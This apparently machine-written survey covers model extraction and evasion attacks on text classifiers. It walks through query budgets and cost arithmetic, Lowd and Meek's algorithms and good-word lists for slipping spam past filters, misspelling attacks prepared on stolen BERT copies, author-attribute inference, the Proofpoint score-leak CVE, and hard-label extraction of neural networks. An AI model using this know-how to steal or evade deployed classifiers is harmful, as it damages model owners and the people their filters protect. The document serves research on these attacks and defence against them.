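Shafran and colleagues also make an argument about money. Suppose a developer labels n examples and an attacker sends m queries. Ignoring the cost of training, which both have to pay, stealing the model saves money only if

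m × (price per query + cost of collecting a text) < n × (price per label + cost of collecting a text)

Their example is a collection of 60,000 small photographs, which would cost about $2,400 to label at 4 cents each. One attack that generates its own images needs 20 million queries, so it saves money only if a query costs less than 0.012 cents. An attacker who already has 3,000 of the photographs (5%) and needs only one query for each breaks even at 80 cents per query.

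The same arithmetic gives a different result for sentiment. Having the target label a short text costs 0.03 cents at Amazon's list price, while a person would charge 4 cents. But this saves less than $20 on 500 texts. SST-2 and IMDB already come with free true labels, so an attacker doesn't need to send 500 queries to a film-review classifier to save on labelling.

However, an attacker who wants to evade the classifier cares most about the reviews it gets wrong, and true labels alone don't help find those. Shafran and colleagues left attacks with this aim out of their study, partly because the published ones need so many queries. Their argument therefore applies mainly to attackers who want a free classifier.

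An attacker who wants to copy the target's errors as well as its correct answers has a harder task. When Oliynyk and colleagues copied their image classifiers with 45,000 original photographs, the copies reproduced 95% to 98% of the target's correct answers but only 21% to 51% of its errors. Some errors depend on chance events in training that no copy can repeat. Jagielski and colleagues found that random variation in the graphics processor's arithmetic is enough to make two training runs produce different models.

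A target's answers may also contain information that the attacker can't look up. Suppose a company's staff have labelled 50,000 customer emails and decided that any request for a refund counts as negative, however polite. The correct label then depends on the company's own convention, which outsiders can learn only from the classifier. Shafran and colleagues accept a similar point about medical data, where labels from other sources would be expensive. Jagielski and colleagues attacked an image model trained on a billion images and used its answers to cut their own model's error rate by 10%.

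### The baseline that needs no queries

Without querying the target, an attacker could download a public sentiment classifier or ask a chat model to label reviews. How often would those labels match the target's?

The lower limit of a + b − 1 on agreement between two classifiers with accuracies a and b applies here too. Agreement is this low only when their errors never overlap. A target with 93% accuracy and a public model with 95% must therefore agree on at least 88% of texts. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 0.93 × 0.95 + 0.07 × 0.05, or 88.7%. The real figure is probably higher, because many models tend to misclassify the same ambiguous or sarcastic sentences, but it can't exceed 98%.

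*Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports SST-2 accuracies of 85% to 95% for a GPT and a Gemini model, with several kinds of prompt and no further training. The next table gives the lowest possible agreement between these models and Dai and colleagues' SST-2 target, which was 92.6% accurate, assuming the models' accuracies would be the same on the sentences used to test the target.

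| Zero-query classifier | Accuracy on SST-2 | Agreement with the target, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, best prompt | 95% | 88% |
| GPT, with several examples in the prompt | 93% | 86% |
| GPT, basic prompt | 91% | 84% |
| Gemini, basic prompt | 85% | 78% |

Even in the worst case, the Gemini model with its best prompt would agree with the target more often than MeaeQ's copies, which used 536 queries and agreed with it 86.5% of the time on average.

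A BERT model in Gardner and colleagues' contrast-set study correctly labelled 93.8% of 488 unedited IMDB test reviews. If it were as accurate on the reviews Dai and colleagues used, it would agree with their 89.0% accurate target on at least 82.8% of them. MeaeQ's copies reached 79.9% agreement with 320 queries. Copies trained on 800 random IMDB reviews reached 85.6%, which is above that minimum, but the public BERT model would reach 84.2% if its errors were independent of the target's.

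Copies made from more answers do better. The BERT-base copy made from 1,536 scores agreed with its target on 91.6% of SST-2 sentences, above all of these minimums. But a public model's actual agreement could be well above its minimum, so this doesn't prove that the copy beat one, and the formula can only be used to show that a copy is unimpressive.

Public models also do best on English film reviews. In the same study of GPT and Gemini prompts, the best accuracy on SB10k, a collection with a third, neutral class, was 72%. At that accuracy, the minimum agreement is too low to be very informative. Results in other languages are mixed. On South Slavic texts, most of the untrained chat models in *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) matched or beat a BERT-like classifier trained on a large labelled collection. On Turkish texts with three classes, trained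 BERT models did best in *Do We Still Need Fine Tuning?* (2026). *Sentiment Analysis on Movie Reviews* (2026), a survey, cites a comparison across 26 datasets in which large language models did well on simple sentiment tasks but fell behind smaller trained models on complex ones.

Public models may also have been trained on the reviews in SST-2 and IMDB, which would give them an unfair advantage on those datasets. Oliynyk and colleagues recommend checking whether the attacker's data overlaps with the target's. If the target were trained on a company's private emails, a public model would probably agree with it less often, and the target's answers would help the attacker more.

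### Evidence that a copy has learned the target

The copy should at least agree with the target more often than the best available public model does on the same test texts. Otherwise, there is no evidence that the queries helped. A stricter test is to train a second model from the same encoder on the copy's training texts, but with true labels. If the copy agrees with the target more often than this second model does, the difference must come from the target's answers or from luck in training. Repeating the training several times would help rule out luck.

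The target's errors give a more direct measure. With two classes, a copy repeats an error whenever it is also wrong about that text. The share of all texts that both models get wrong follows from three figures that many papers report:

both wrong = (agreement − copy's accuracy + 1 − target's accuracy) / 2

For MeaeQ's copies of the SST-2 target with 536 queries, this is (0.865 − 0.848 + 0.0745)/2, or 4.6% of the sentences. The target was wrong on 7.45%, so the copies repeated 61% of its errors. The same calculation works for other copies:

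| Target and source of queries | Queries | Target's errors repeated | Target's correct answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, MeaeQ | 201 | 60% | 16% |
| SST-2, MeaeQ | 536 | 61% | 11% |
| IMDB, random IMDB reviews | 800 | 68% | 12% |
| SST-2, Wikipedia sentences with scores (Krishna and colleagues) | 67,349 | 75% | 4% |

When MeaeQ's copies were trained on 536 of the target's answers instead of 201, they repeated about the same share of its errors but missed fewer of its correct answers. The extra queries seem to have taught the copies more about sentiment in general than about this target's peculiarities. Copies can also repeat errors they didn't learn from the target, since a model trained without its answers would get many of the same difficult sentences wrong. The 60% of errors repeated would be evidence of copying if an equally accurate model trained on true labels repeated only,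 say, 40%. Dai and colleagues didn't train such a model. Shafran and colleagues did, on other tasks, but compared only its accuracy.

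## What does a partial copy give the attacker?

A copy made from a few hundred answers misplaces much of the target's boundary, but an attacker can sometimes succeed with only a small part of it. An attacker who wants to get one message past a filter needs to know the boundary only near that message. One who wants a list of words that help many messages through needs the signs of a few dozen weights. Someone who wants to launch a rival sentiment service may not need the target's boundary at all.

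### The cheapest change that gets a text through

Lowd and Meek treat evasion as a problem of cost. A spammer has an ideal message, which the filter blocks, and every change makes it a worse advertisement. The cost of sending a different message x is

cost(x) = a₁|x₁ − x₁*| + a₂|x₂ − x₂*| + … + aₙ|xₙ − xₙ*|

where xᵢ is the value of feature i in the new message, xᵢ* is its value in the ideal one, and aᵢ is the cost of changing it by one unit. If the features record only which words are present and every change costs 1, this is simply the number of words added or removed. The spammer wants the cheapest message that gets through. They already have one legitimate email that does, but it may differ from the ideal message in hundreds of words.

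When a linear classifier's features can take any value, the cheapest solution changes only one of them, the one with the largest weight per unit of cost. A word that is only present or absent can't be added twice, so the spammer usually needs several words, and finding the sign of every weight is NP-hard. Lowd and Meek's algorithm avoids that problem. It starts from the legitimate email and repeats two steps:

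1. Undo any change that isn't needed to get the message through.
2. Look for two changes that a single new change can replace.

Each success lowers the cost by one. When neither step works any more, the message costs at most twice the minimum.

A small example shows why. Suppose a review is 3.0 points short of a positive label and the best solution changes two words. Together they are worth at least 3.0, so one of them is worth at least 1.5. Now suppose the algorithm has reached a version with five changes. Step 1 can't undo any of them, so any four are worth less than 3.0 together. If we split those four into two pairs, one pair must be worth less than 1.5. Replacing it with the stronger word from the best solution keeps the label positive, so the algorithm isn't finished. It can stop only at four changes or fewer. (The full proof also covers solutions that share some changes.)

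The algorithm can still miss the best answer. For example, it may find three changes worth 1.1 each, a total of 3.3, when the review needs all three. Replacing two of them with one change worth 1.6 gives only 2.7, which is too little, so the algorithm would stop at three changes even if two worth 1.6 and 1.5 would have been enough.

### The spam-filter experiment

Lowd and Meek tested the algorithm on their naive Bayes and maximum entropy filters, trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages labelled by the recipients. The filters used almost 290,000 features, but the attacker could add or remove only words from one of three lists: 23,000 dictionary words, the 1,000 English words most common in the training data, or 1,000 random English words. They ran the attack 1,000 times for each combination of filter and list, and used the filter's actual weights to calculate the minimum cost.

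| Word list | Filter | Median words changed | Median cost relative to the minimum | Median queries | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | Naive Bayes | 23 | 1.136 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Dictionary | Maximum entropy | 10 | 1.167 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Common | Naive Bayes | 34 | 1.105 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Common | Maximum entropy | 12 | 1.108 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
| Random | Naive Bayes | 31 | 1.120 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
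| Random | Maximum entropy | 12 | 1.158 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

The median cost was always within 17% of the minimum, and the worst message's cost was 50% above the minimum. These figures exclude the sizeable minority of runs in which the attacker never found a boundary pair to start from.

The results are good, but they required far more queries than the attacker's 500. Even the easiest setting took a median of 9,000. Step 2 takes many queries because testing one pair of changes against a list of 1,000 words can take 1,000 queries. Lowd and Meek had already reduced the total by remembering which changes had failed and testing only a fraction of the pairs. They designed the algorithm to be easy to analyse, and expected that an attacker who knew the domain could use far fewer queries.

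An attacker with a few hundred queries can still carry out step 1. If the two messages differ in 200 words, one pass through the changes takes 200 queries. The hard-label attacks on text do much the same when they restore original words. The resulting message gets past the classifier, but it may be changed more than twice as much as necessary.

### Words that work on many messages

A spammer can reuse one list of words typical of legitimate email across thousands of messages, because a linear filter gives a word the same weight in every message. The spammer therefore doesn't need to find the smallest change for each one. Lowd and Meek measured how many of these "good words" a spammer has to add to get half of the currently blocked spam through in a companion study.

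| How the attacker chooses the words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a dictionary | Doesn't work | Doesn't work |
| The most frequent words in ordinary English | 898 to 1,920 | 845 to 2,110 |
| Words much more frequent in ordinary English than in spam | 112 to 257 | 149 to 735 |
| By testing words on the filter | About 30 | About 30 |

The ranges cover four sources of ordinary English: news articles, written English, spoken English and posts from the Usenet discussion network. Random words made a message look more like spam, probably because spammers were already padding their messages with them. The method in the third row requires no queries, only public text and a collection of spam. But the attacker can't tell in advance which source to use. News articles were the best source against naive Bayes, requiring 112 words, and the worst against maximum entropy,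 requiring 735.

The attacker tests each candidate word by adding it to the blocked message in a boundary pair, which takes one query per word. A slower version looks for the strongest good words by first adding a word typical of spam, so the message gets through only if the candidate outweighs that word.

An attacker with 300 queries could combine the two approaches by using public text to draw up 200 candidates, then testing each one and keeping those that work. The average good word covered 2.4% of the distance needed to get the median blocked message past naive Bayes, and 2.3% for maximum entropy, so 41 to 44 average words would be enough. The strongest word in the maximum entropy filter covered 63% of the distance, compared with 13% for the strongest word in naive Bayes. Maximum entropy was more accurate, missing 31% less spam, but a few of its words were much more useful to an attacker.

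Padding is less useful against a sentiment classifier. A reader can ignore 30 irrelevant words at the end of an advertisement, but 30 words of praise at the end of a complaint make it much less negative. The attacker would have to find words that the target classifies as positive but a reader hardly notices.

### Curved boundaries

The guarantee above of a near-minimal cost applies only to linear classifiers. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extends the search to any classifier with at least one convex class. A class is convex if the straight line between any two of its members stays inside it. Both classes of a linear classifier are convex. A detector that accepts every input within a certain distance of a typical one also has a convex accepted class.

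Suppose the blocked class is convex and a unit of change counts the same in every feature. The attacker picks a total amount of change, C, and applies all of it to one feature at a time, once upwards and once downwards. With D features, this gives 2D messages. If the filter blocks them all, it must also block every other message changed by C or less, because those messages lie between the ones already tried. The smallest change that gets through is then larger than C. If any of the 2D messages gets through, the smallest change is C or less. The attacker then tries a new amount between the known limits.

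The number of rounds needed to get within a fraction ε of the minimum is

L = log₂( log₂(upper limit / lower limit) / log₂(1 + ε) ), rounded up

If the limits start 16-fold apart and the attacker wants to come within 10% of the minimum, L is 5. With 20 features, the search takes at most 40 × 5 = 200 queries, and with 100 features, at most 1,000. In a better version, the number of queries grows as L + D√L. In the worst case, though, any method needs at least one query per feature, or 20,000 for a vocabulary of 20,000 words.

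This takes far fewer queries than copying the boundary, which for convex classes in general requires a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of features. An attacker may therefore be able to evade a classifier that they could not feasibly copy. The advantage disappears for linear classifiers, where the number of queries grows at the same rate for both tasks. It is also smaller when the accepted class is the convex one, because the query count of the best method known to Nelson and colleagues grows roughly as D⁵.

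These results assume that the attacker can set every feature to any value, which text doesn't allow, and that one class is convex, which may not hold for a neural sentiment classifier. *Classifier Evasion*, by Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, lists as an open problem how a classifier that attackers train themselves could guide the search. It suggests that the minimum cost of evading this copy could serve as a first estimate of the minimum cost for the target.

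### Misleading texts prepared on a copy

A simpler approach is to find a misleading text using only the copy, then send it to the target. *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!* tests this on two classifiers, one trained on reviews from Yelp and the other on reviews from Trustpilot, a consumer review site. The researchers copied each target by sending it Amazon reviews and collecting its scores. They used as many queries as the target had training examples, 22,142 for Trustpilot and 520,000 for Yelp.

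They then used the copy's gradients, which show how much each word affects its output, to find the most influential words in a review. Only someone with access to the inside of a model can calculate its gradients. They misspelled those words, for example by swapping letters or writing "0h" for "oh", and sent the altered reviews to the target, which mislabelled 48.6% of the Trustpilot texts and 35.5% of the Yelp ones. Three older attacks that don't use gradients had success rates of 16% to 28%. With five times as many queries, the gradient attack's success rate rose to 43.3% on Yelp but didn't improve on Trustpilot.

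The attack didn't cause all of these errors, because the target already mislabelled 14.5% of unaltered Trustpilot reviews and 4.4% of unaltered Yelp reviews. The researchers also didn't try preparing the altered texts on a BERT classifier trained without the target's answers. Two models built on the same encoder probably share many weaknesses, so a free public classifier might have worked nearly as well as the copy.

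Once the copy exists, each attempt takes one query. At the Trustpilot and Yelp success rates, an attacker who can move on to another text after a failure would need two or three queries per success. But building the Trustpilot copy took 22,142 queries. Some attacks that search the target's boundary directly allow 100 queries per text, so that many queries would be enough for 221 direct attacks, and the queries for the Yelp copy would be enough for 5,200. An attacker with only a few texts to disguise would use fewer queries by attacking the target directly.

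A copy made with fewer queries might change this calculation. With about 2,200 queries, a tenth as many, the Trustpilot copy was 80.0% accurate, compared with 85.5% for the target. The researchers didn't measure how many misleading texts transferred from that copy to the target, and 2,200 queries is still more than four times a budget of 500.

### Private details about authors

A copy might also reveal something about the people whose texts the target was trained on. In *Killing One Bird with Two Stones*, Chen, He and colleagues (2021) ran texts through a copy and trained a second classifier on the vectors its encoder produced. This classifier guessed the author's gender and age group or, for news articles, which of five people the article mentioned. To train it, an attacker needs some texts with known answers, so Chen and colleagues set aside 10% of each collection.

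| Collection and private detail | Always guessing the commonest value | Vectors from public BERT | Vectors from the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustpilot reviews, age and gender | 61.9% | 50.6% | 64.0% |
| Blog posts, age and gender | 50.4% | 56.0% | 65.7% |
| News articles, people mentioned | 50.1% | 30.6% | 84.2% |

The first two rows show accuracy. The last shows F1, a measure that penalizes both missed names and false alarms.

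On Trustpilot, the only sentiment task in the table, the copy beat the simplest possible guess by about two percentage points. The leak was much larger for news. But public BERT is a weak baseline because it did worse than guessing on both. A fairer baseline would be a BERT model trained for the same task on labels from another source. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the information came from the target or whether training for the task makes such details easier to extract.

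The attack is also limited to guessing a missing detail about a text the attacker already has, so it can't recover a review they have never seen. The copies behind these figures took thousands of queries, as many as the target had training examples, so the experiment gives little reason to expect a serious leak from a sentiment classifier after a few hundred.

### A copy that beats its target

An attacker who wants a classifier for a new kind of text can use the target to label training data cheaply. In *Student Surpasses Teacher*, Xu, He and colleagues (2021) sent financial documents and short film reviews to Google's and IBM's commercial sentiment services and trained BERT on the scores. The table shows accuracy against human labels.

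| Text | Service | Queries | Service's accuracy | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial documents | Google | 1,968 | 68.4% | 83.9% |
| Financial documents | IBM | 1,968 | 58.7% | 85.0% |
| Film reviews | Google | 9,613 | 84.6% | 88.3% |
| Film reviews | IBM | 9,613 | 87.3% | 89.2% |

A copy trained on both services' answers reached 89.8% on the financial documents. The query counts include the texts used for testing, so an attacker would need at most 1,572 financial documents for training and validation. Apart from the good-word lists, no other use comes this close to a budget of hundreds of queries.

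A model can learn to be right from answers that are often wrong, perhaps because training averages out errors that follow no clear pattern. Suppose a service labels ten documents containing "profits rose" and gets seven right. A copy trained on those labels may learn that the phrase is usually positive and label all ten correctly. Xu and colleagues attribute the improvement to training the copy on text from the new domain. They found a smaller gain with hard labels when they tested their own target, a film-review classifier that was 74.9% accurate on the financial documents. Its copy reached 80.3% with hard labels and 82.0% with scores.

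The attack on IBM's service failed, though, if judged by agreement. The attacker's copy was 26.3 points more accurate than IBM's classifier, so the two could agree on at most 73.7% of texts. This makes the copy a poor guide to where IBM's boundary lies.

The savings were also modest. Xu and colleagues estimated that having people label the financial collection would cost $98. A BERT model trained on human labels was 97.7% accurate, so an attacker who could spend $98 would get a much better classifier by paying for the labels.

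### The Proofpoint case

Proofpoint sells an email filter that can write its scores into message headers, the technical lines that mail programs usually hide. According to NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software vulnerabilities, an attacker could collect these scores and build a "copy-cat" of the filter's classifier. The attacker could then use what the copy revealed to write emails that received better scores. The entry covers versions of the product up to September 2019.

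Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) explains that if a customer's system accepted an email for a recipient who didn't exist, another mail server might later return it to an outsider with the scores still in the header. Proofpoint argued that the risk was small because the copied score was an intermediate one that the product didn't use directly to block spam, and because most customers also had a second scoring system that adapted to each recipient in real time. It rated the severity 3.7 out of 10, which counts as low. *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists the same rating.

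Proofpoint had an interest in playing down the problem, but its point about the intermediate score matters because an attacker could copy that score perfectly and still not know which emails the full product would block. A spammer doesn't need the exact boundary, though. If the words that improve the intermediate score usually improve the final decision too, the copy can supply a list of good words. The case shows that outsiders could copy part of a commercial filter, but not that a few hundred queries would be enough, since neither NIST's description nor Proofpoint's response gives the number of emails required.

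### What average agreement hides

Suppose a copy always matches the target on the 90% of texts far from the boundary and guesses on the other 10%. Its agreement is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 95%

On SST-2's 872 validation sentences, this copy would disagree with the target about 44 times, all among the 87 sentences nearest the boundary. A second copy could also reach 95% agreement but spread its disagreements evenly, so that only four or five fell among those 87. Someone who wants a free classifier has little reason to prefer one copy to the other. But the difference matters to someone looking for the smallest edit that changes a label, because that edit ends just across the boundary, where the first copy matches the target only about half the time.

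In the experiments with misspelled reviews, a copy's accuracy also did not reliably indicate how useful it was for evasion. When the Yelp target returned hard labels instead of scores, the copy's accuracy fell only from 94.1% to 93.7%, but the share of misleading texts that also fooled the target fell from 35.5% to 21.6%. In a test on news topics, the researchers used BERT-base to copy six models. The copies' accuracies were all between 89.3% and 90.5%, but the share of misleading texts that also fooled the target ranged from 27.7% to 47.5%.

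An attacker can check how well a copy matches the target near the boundary by testing it on a dozen boundary pairs, preferably made from lightly edited real reviews. The target labels the two texts in each pair differently. If the copy's boundary doesn't pass between them, the copy gives both the same label and matches the target on only one. A copy that did this on all twelve pairs would agree with the target on 12 of the 24 texts, no better than random guessing, even if it agreed on 95% of ordinary reviews.

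## How few queries could ever be enough?

An attacker who sends n texts and receives a hard label for each can see at most 2ⁿ different sequences of answers. Each sequence leads to one copy, so the attacker can build at most 2ⁿ different copies, however well they choose the texts. If there are more than 2ⁿ possible targets, some of them must lead to the same copy, which can't match them all.

Suppose the target is a linear classifier with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, and each word is equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the others. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns of signs, so the attacker needs at least 1,000 hard labels to be sure of getting every sign right. With 200 labels, they can distinguish at most 2²⁰⁰ patterns, or one in every 2⁸⁰⁰.

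Getting most of the signs right also takes many queries. Any single copy gets at least 900 of the 1,000 signs right for about 2⁴⁶⁵ of the possible patterns. To cover every pattern, the attacker needs about 2⁵³⁵ different copies, and choosing among them takes about 535 hard labels. With 200 labels, no method can get more than about 76% of the signs right on average. Testing 200 words and guessing the other 800 gets 60%.

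These are minimums, and a real attack usually needs more. The count ignores computing time and assumes the attacker can always find a text that divides the remaining candidates evenly. In a classifier that ignores repeated words, the signs of some words may never affect a label, as Lowd and Meek's NP-completeness proof illustrates. A hard label carries a full bit of information only if both answers were equally likely. If one label is 30 times as common as the other, as in Dai and colleagues' hate speech example, the average answer carries only 0.21 bits, and 191 queries carry about 39 bits.

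### Scores and prior knowledge

A probability rounded to two decimals has 101 possible values, so it can carry up to 6.7 bits. Two hundred such scores can carry up to about 1,330 bits, so counting bits no longer rules out recovering 1,000 signs from them. Rounding to four decimals instead raises the limit to 13.3 bits per score.

One score can reveal as much as several labels. Suppose the attacker knows that five words each have a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1 and that a text's log-odds are the sum of its word weights. They write a text that contains the first word once, the second twice, and the others 4, 8 and 16 times. Each of the 32 possible patterns of signs gives a different total, and the probabilities still differ after rounding to two decimals, so one score reveals all five signs. Learning them from hard labels would take at least five queries.

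Prior knowledge reduces the number of candidates, but a hard label still carries at most one bit. If a public list of positive and negative words is right about 98% of the 1,000 words, about 141 bits of uncertainty remain, and 200 hard labels might be enough to find the 20 or so exceptions. If the list is right about only 90%, 469 bits remain, and 200 labels are too few to find every exception. Knowing that only ten words matter also reduces the number of candidates, which is why group testing could find those words with fewer than 100 queries.

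A pretrained encoder and a collection of real reviews also narrow down the candidates, which may be why Shafran and colleagues found that the attacker's data mattered so much.

### When choosing queries saves labels

Counting gives only a lower bound on the number of queries a good method needs. Research on active learning addresses how many it actually needs. In active learning, a program chooses which examples to have labelled, usually to save human labelling work. Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out that model extraction is the same problem, except that the target model labels the examples instead of a person. Any active learning method that composes its own examples is therefore also an extraction attack, with the same number of queries.

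Let ε be the share of texts on which the copy and the target disagree. In the simplest case, each text is represented by a single number, and the target labels it positive if the number is above a threshold. An attacker who queries texts at random needs a number of labels proportional to 1/ε, because few texts fall near the threshold. Binary search for the threshold needs about log₂(1/ε) labels. For 5% disagreement, 1/ε is 20 and log₂(1/ε) is about 4.3.

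Under favourable conditions, the saving also applies to linear classifiers with d features. Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite methods that need about d × log(1/ε) labels, whereas the standard guarantee for random examples grows as d/ε. These methods assume that the target is exactly linear, its boundary passes through the origin, and the data follow a log-concave distribution, such as a bell curve. Dasgupta (2005), in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning*, gives a similar figure of about d × log(d/ε) labels for points spread evenly over a sphere. *Learning Halfspaces With Membership Queries* (2020) presents a method that creates its own examples and needs a nearly optimal number of labels for evenly spread data.

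If the boundary doesn't have to pass through the origin, most of the saving can disappear, even in two dimensions. Dasgupta's example places all the data on a circle. A straight line can cut off a small arc, so the target might label everything positive except one arc that contains 5% of the data. The circle can be divided into 20 such arcs, and a positive answer in one rules out only that arc. The attacker has to try about ten to have an even chance of finding the negative one. If the arc contains 1% of the data, they have to try about 50.

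Only the search for the rare class is slow. Once the attacker has a positive and a negative point, they can find both ends of the arc by binary search. When the classes are balanced, a few random queries are enough to find one of each. *The true sample complexity of active learning* similarly argues that lower bounds of order 1/ε need careful interpretation, because active learning often brings exponential savings eventually. But an attacker with 200 queries may run out before then. If 1% of texts are negative, finding the first one at random takes 100 queries on average.

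*Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025) gives a lower bound on the number of labels needed when queries are chosen from a pool of m texts, a share p of which belongs to the rarer class. For some linear boundaries in d dimensions, that number must grow at least as fast as d/(p × log m), apart from smaller factors. Reducing p from 50% to 1% multiplies this bound by 50, while enlarging the pool from a thousand texts to a million only halves it.

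An attacker who can compose any input can avoid the problem. In the circle example, they can query points far outside the circle. The line that cuts off a tiny arc divides the plane into two large regions, so negative points are easy to find out there, and halving then locates the line. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) compares the two settings for linear boundaries in two dimensions, with no assumption about how the data are distributed. The number of labels needed is proportional to 1/ε in the worst case when choosing from a pool, and to log(1/ε) when composing inputs freely.

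An attacker can use this method on a classifier that counts repeated words, because a text made of 100 copies of "dull" produces a point far outside the usual range. The method is harder to use on a neural classifier. Chandrasekaran and colleagues warn that choosing a point in a model's internal feature space works only if some real input produces that point. An attacker who wants a particular vector from BERT may find that no text produces it.

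### A known encoder with 768 numbers

Suppose the target is a linear layer on top of a frozen encoder that the attacker knows, such as BERT-base with its 768 numbers, and the attacker wants 95% agreement using only hard labels. The rule for favourable cases gives

d × log₂(1/ε) = 768 × 4.3 ≈ 3,300 queries

This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the rule leaves out a constant multiplier, which may be close to one. Chandrasekaran and colleagues recovered 64 weights with 900 queries, and the same formula gives 850. The comparison is inexact, because their error of 0.0001 was a distance between weights, not a share of texts.

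A counting argument gives a firmer minimum for the same problem. If the vectors point evenly in all directions and both boundaries pass through the origin, the copy and the target disagree on a share of texts equal to the angle between their boundaries divided by 180 degrees. So 95% agreement requires an angle of at most 9 degrees. In 768 dimensions, only about one in 2²⁰⁶⁰ directions lies that close to a given one. An attacker who starts with no idea of the direction and fits a linear copy therefore needs at least 2,060 hard labels.

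| Agreement | Minimum from counting | 768 × log₂(1/ε) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 590 | 1,780 |
| 85% | 880 | 2,100 |
| 90% | 1,310 | 2,550 |
| 95% | 2,060 | 3,320 |

With 200 hard labels, the attacker could expect at most about 68% agreement. Yet with 201 hard labels, the MeaeQ copies of an SST-2 classifier averaged 82.5%. The comparison is loose because Dai and colleagues adjusted the whole encoder, not just a final layer. Still, real sentiment classifiers are evidently easier to copy than the calculation implies.

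A few queries can be enough partly because the vectors of real texts aren't spread evenly in all directions. A good encoder puts most positive reviews in one region and most negative reviews in another. Suppose each class fills a ball of radius 1, and the centres of the two balls are 10 apart. Any two reviews in the same class are then at most 2 apart, and any two in different classes are at least 8 apart. With two queries, one on a review from each class, an attacker can label every other review correctly by checking which of the two is nearer, whether the vectors have 2 dimensions or 768.

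Those two labels barely constrain the boundary, which could run anywhere through the gap. In the example, a boundary halfway between the balls could tilt by up to 78 degrees without changing any review's label. The attacker can predict the classifier's label for every ordinary review, but not for an edited review that falls in the gap.

The classes are rarely this far apart, especially with a frozen encoder. The frozen-encoder targets that Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues copied had low accuracy, which suggests that many positive and negative sentences overlapped.

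### Curved boundaries

A linear boundary has the same direction everywhere, so evidence about one part applies to the rest, but a curved boundary can change direction, so the attacker has to learn each part separately. Dissanayake and Dutta (2024), in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, calculate how quickly the number of queries grows. A counterfactual is an altered input that gets the opposite label, and some systems provide one as an explanation. For example, a bank might tell a rejected applicant that an extra $10,000 of income would have changed the decision.

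If the counterfactual is the closest possible one, the line from the original input to it meets the boundary at a right angle. The attacker therefore learns a point on the boundary and the boundary's direction there, which is enough to draw a flat surface that touches the boundary at that point. With many such surfaces, they can copy a curved region by enclosing it in a many-sided shape, much as straight lines can enclose a circle.

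Dissanayake and Dutta show that with n counterfactuals and d features, the error shrinks in proportion to

n^(−2/(d − 1))

The result assumes a smooth boundary around a convex positive region, inputs spread evenly over the whole feature space, and a large n. In two dimensions, doubling the number of counterfactuals cuts the error to a quarter. With more features, halving the error takes far more of them:

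| Features | Increase in counterfactuals needed to halve the error |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2 times |
| 11 | 32 times |
| 21 | 1,024 times |
| 101 | about 10¹⁵ times |
| 768 | about 10¹¹⁵ times |

The task is even harder when a sentiment API returns only labels, because finding each boundary pair takes several queries, and the pair doesn't show the boundary's direction.

For a linear target, by contrast, one closest counterfactual is enough to determine the whole boundary. Dissanayake and Dutta note that if the system explains only its negative decisions, the attacker has to keep sending inputs until one gets a negative label. If half of all inputs are labeled negative, there is a 97% chance that at least one of five random queries will be.

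They also analyse networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which are artificial neurons that output zero whenever their input is negative. The boundary of such a network consists of flat pieces, and one closest counterfactual on each piece is enough. Suppose there are k pieces, and a random input has a chance of at least v of leading to any given one. The chance that n queries find them all is then at least

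1 − k × (1 − v)ⁿ

With 100 pieces and a v of 1%, this guarantees a 99.6% chance of success with 1,000 queries but only 34% with 500. With 200 queries, the formula gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing. A more convoluted boundary has more pieces and a smaller v, and both increase the number of queries needed.

The measured results were much better than the table for smooth boundaries might suggest. Dissanayake and Dutta used 400 queries to copy small neural networks trained on four tabular datasets about people, covering details such as income or criminal record. When the copies had the same design as the target, they agreed with it on 94% to 99% of test records. These targets had few input features compared with a text encoder, and each negative answer came with a counterfactual, which carries far more information than a label.

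Part of the improvement came from how Dissanayake and Dutta trained the copy. Training tends to keep the boundary some distance from every example, so treating counterfactuals as ordinary positive examples moves the copy's boundary too far into the negative region. That method gave 89% to 92% agreement on the same four collections. Dissanayake and Dutta instead penalize the copy only when it gives a counterfactual a probability below 0.5, which lets the boundary pass right next to the counterfactual. An attacker with boundary pairs needs this correction less, since each pair has one example on each side of the boundary.

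The counterfactuals did not need to be the closest possible. On one of the four collections, 200 queries gave 96% agreement whether each counterfactual was computed to be as close as possible or was the nearest real record with a positive label. The same might be true for text, in which case the nearest real review with the opposite label would be a good substitute for an awkwardly edited one.

### Recovering a network exactly

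Attackers can recover the weights of some neural networks using hard labels alone, apart from differences that never affect a label. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, use the flat pieces of a ReLU network's boundary. The boundary bends where it crosses a point at which some neuron switches on or off, so each bend reveals something about that neuron's weights. The attack works as follows:

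1. The attacker finds a point on the decision boundary by halving.
2. They follow the boundary until it bends, and record the location of the bend and the direction of the boundary on either side.
3. After collecting many bends, they work out which ones come from the same neuron. Together, these give the neuron's weights, except for an unknown multiplier.
4. They determine the sign of the multiplier, which shows on which side of the bend the neuron is active.
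5. They repeat the last two steps for the next layer.

Carlini and colleagues tested the method on an image classifier with 832 hidden neurons and 935,370 parameters. The best earlier hard-label attack had succeeded only on networks with up to four neurons. The method's query count and computing time both grow polynomially, in proportion to some fixed power of the network's size. This is much slower than exponential growth, but the number of queries can still be large. The classifier has ten classes, so each answer carries at most 3.3 bits, and learning even one bit about each parameter would take at least 280,000 queries.

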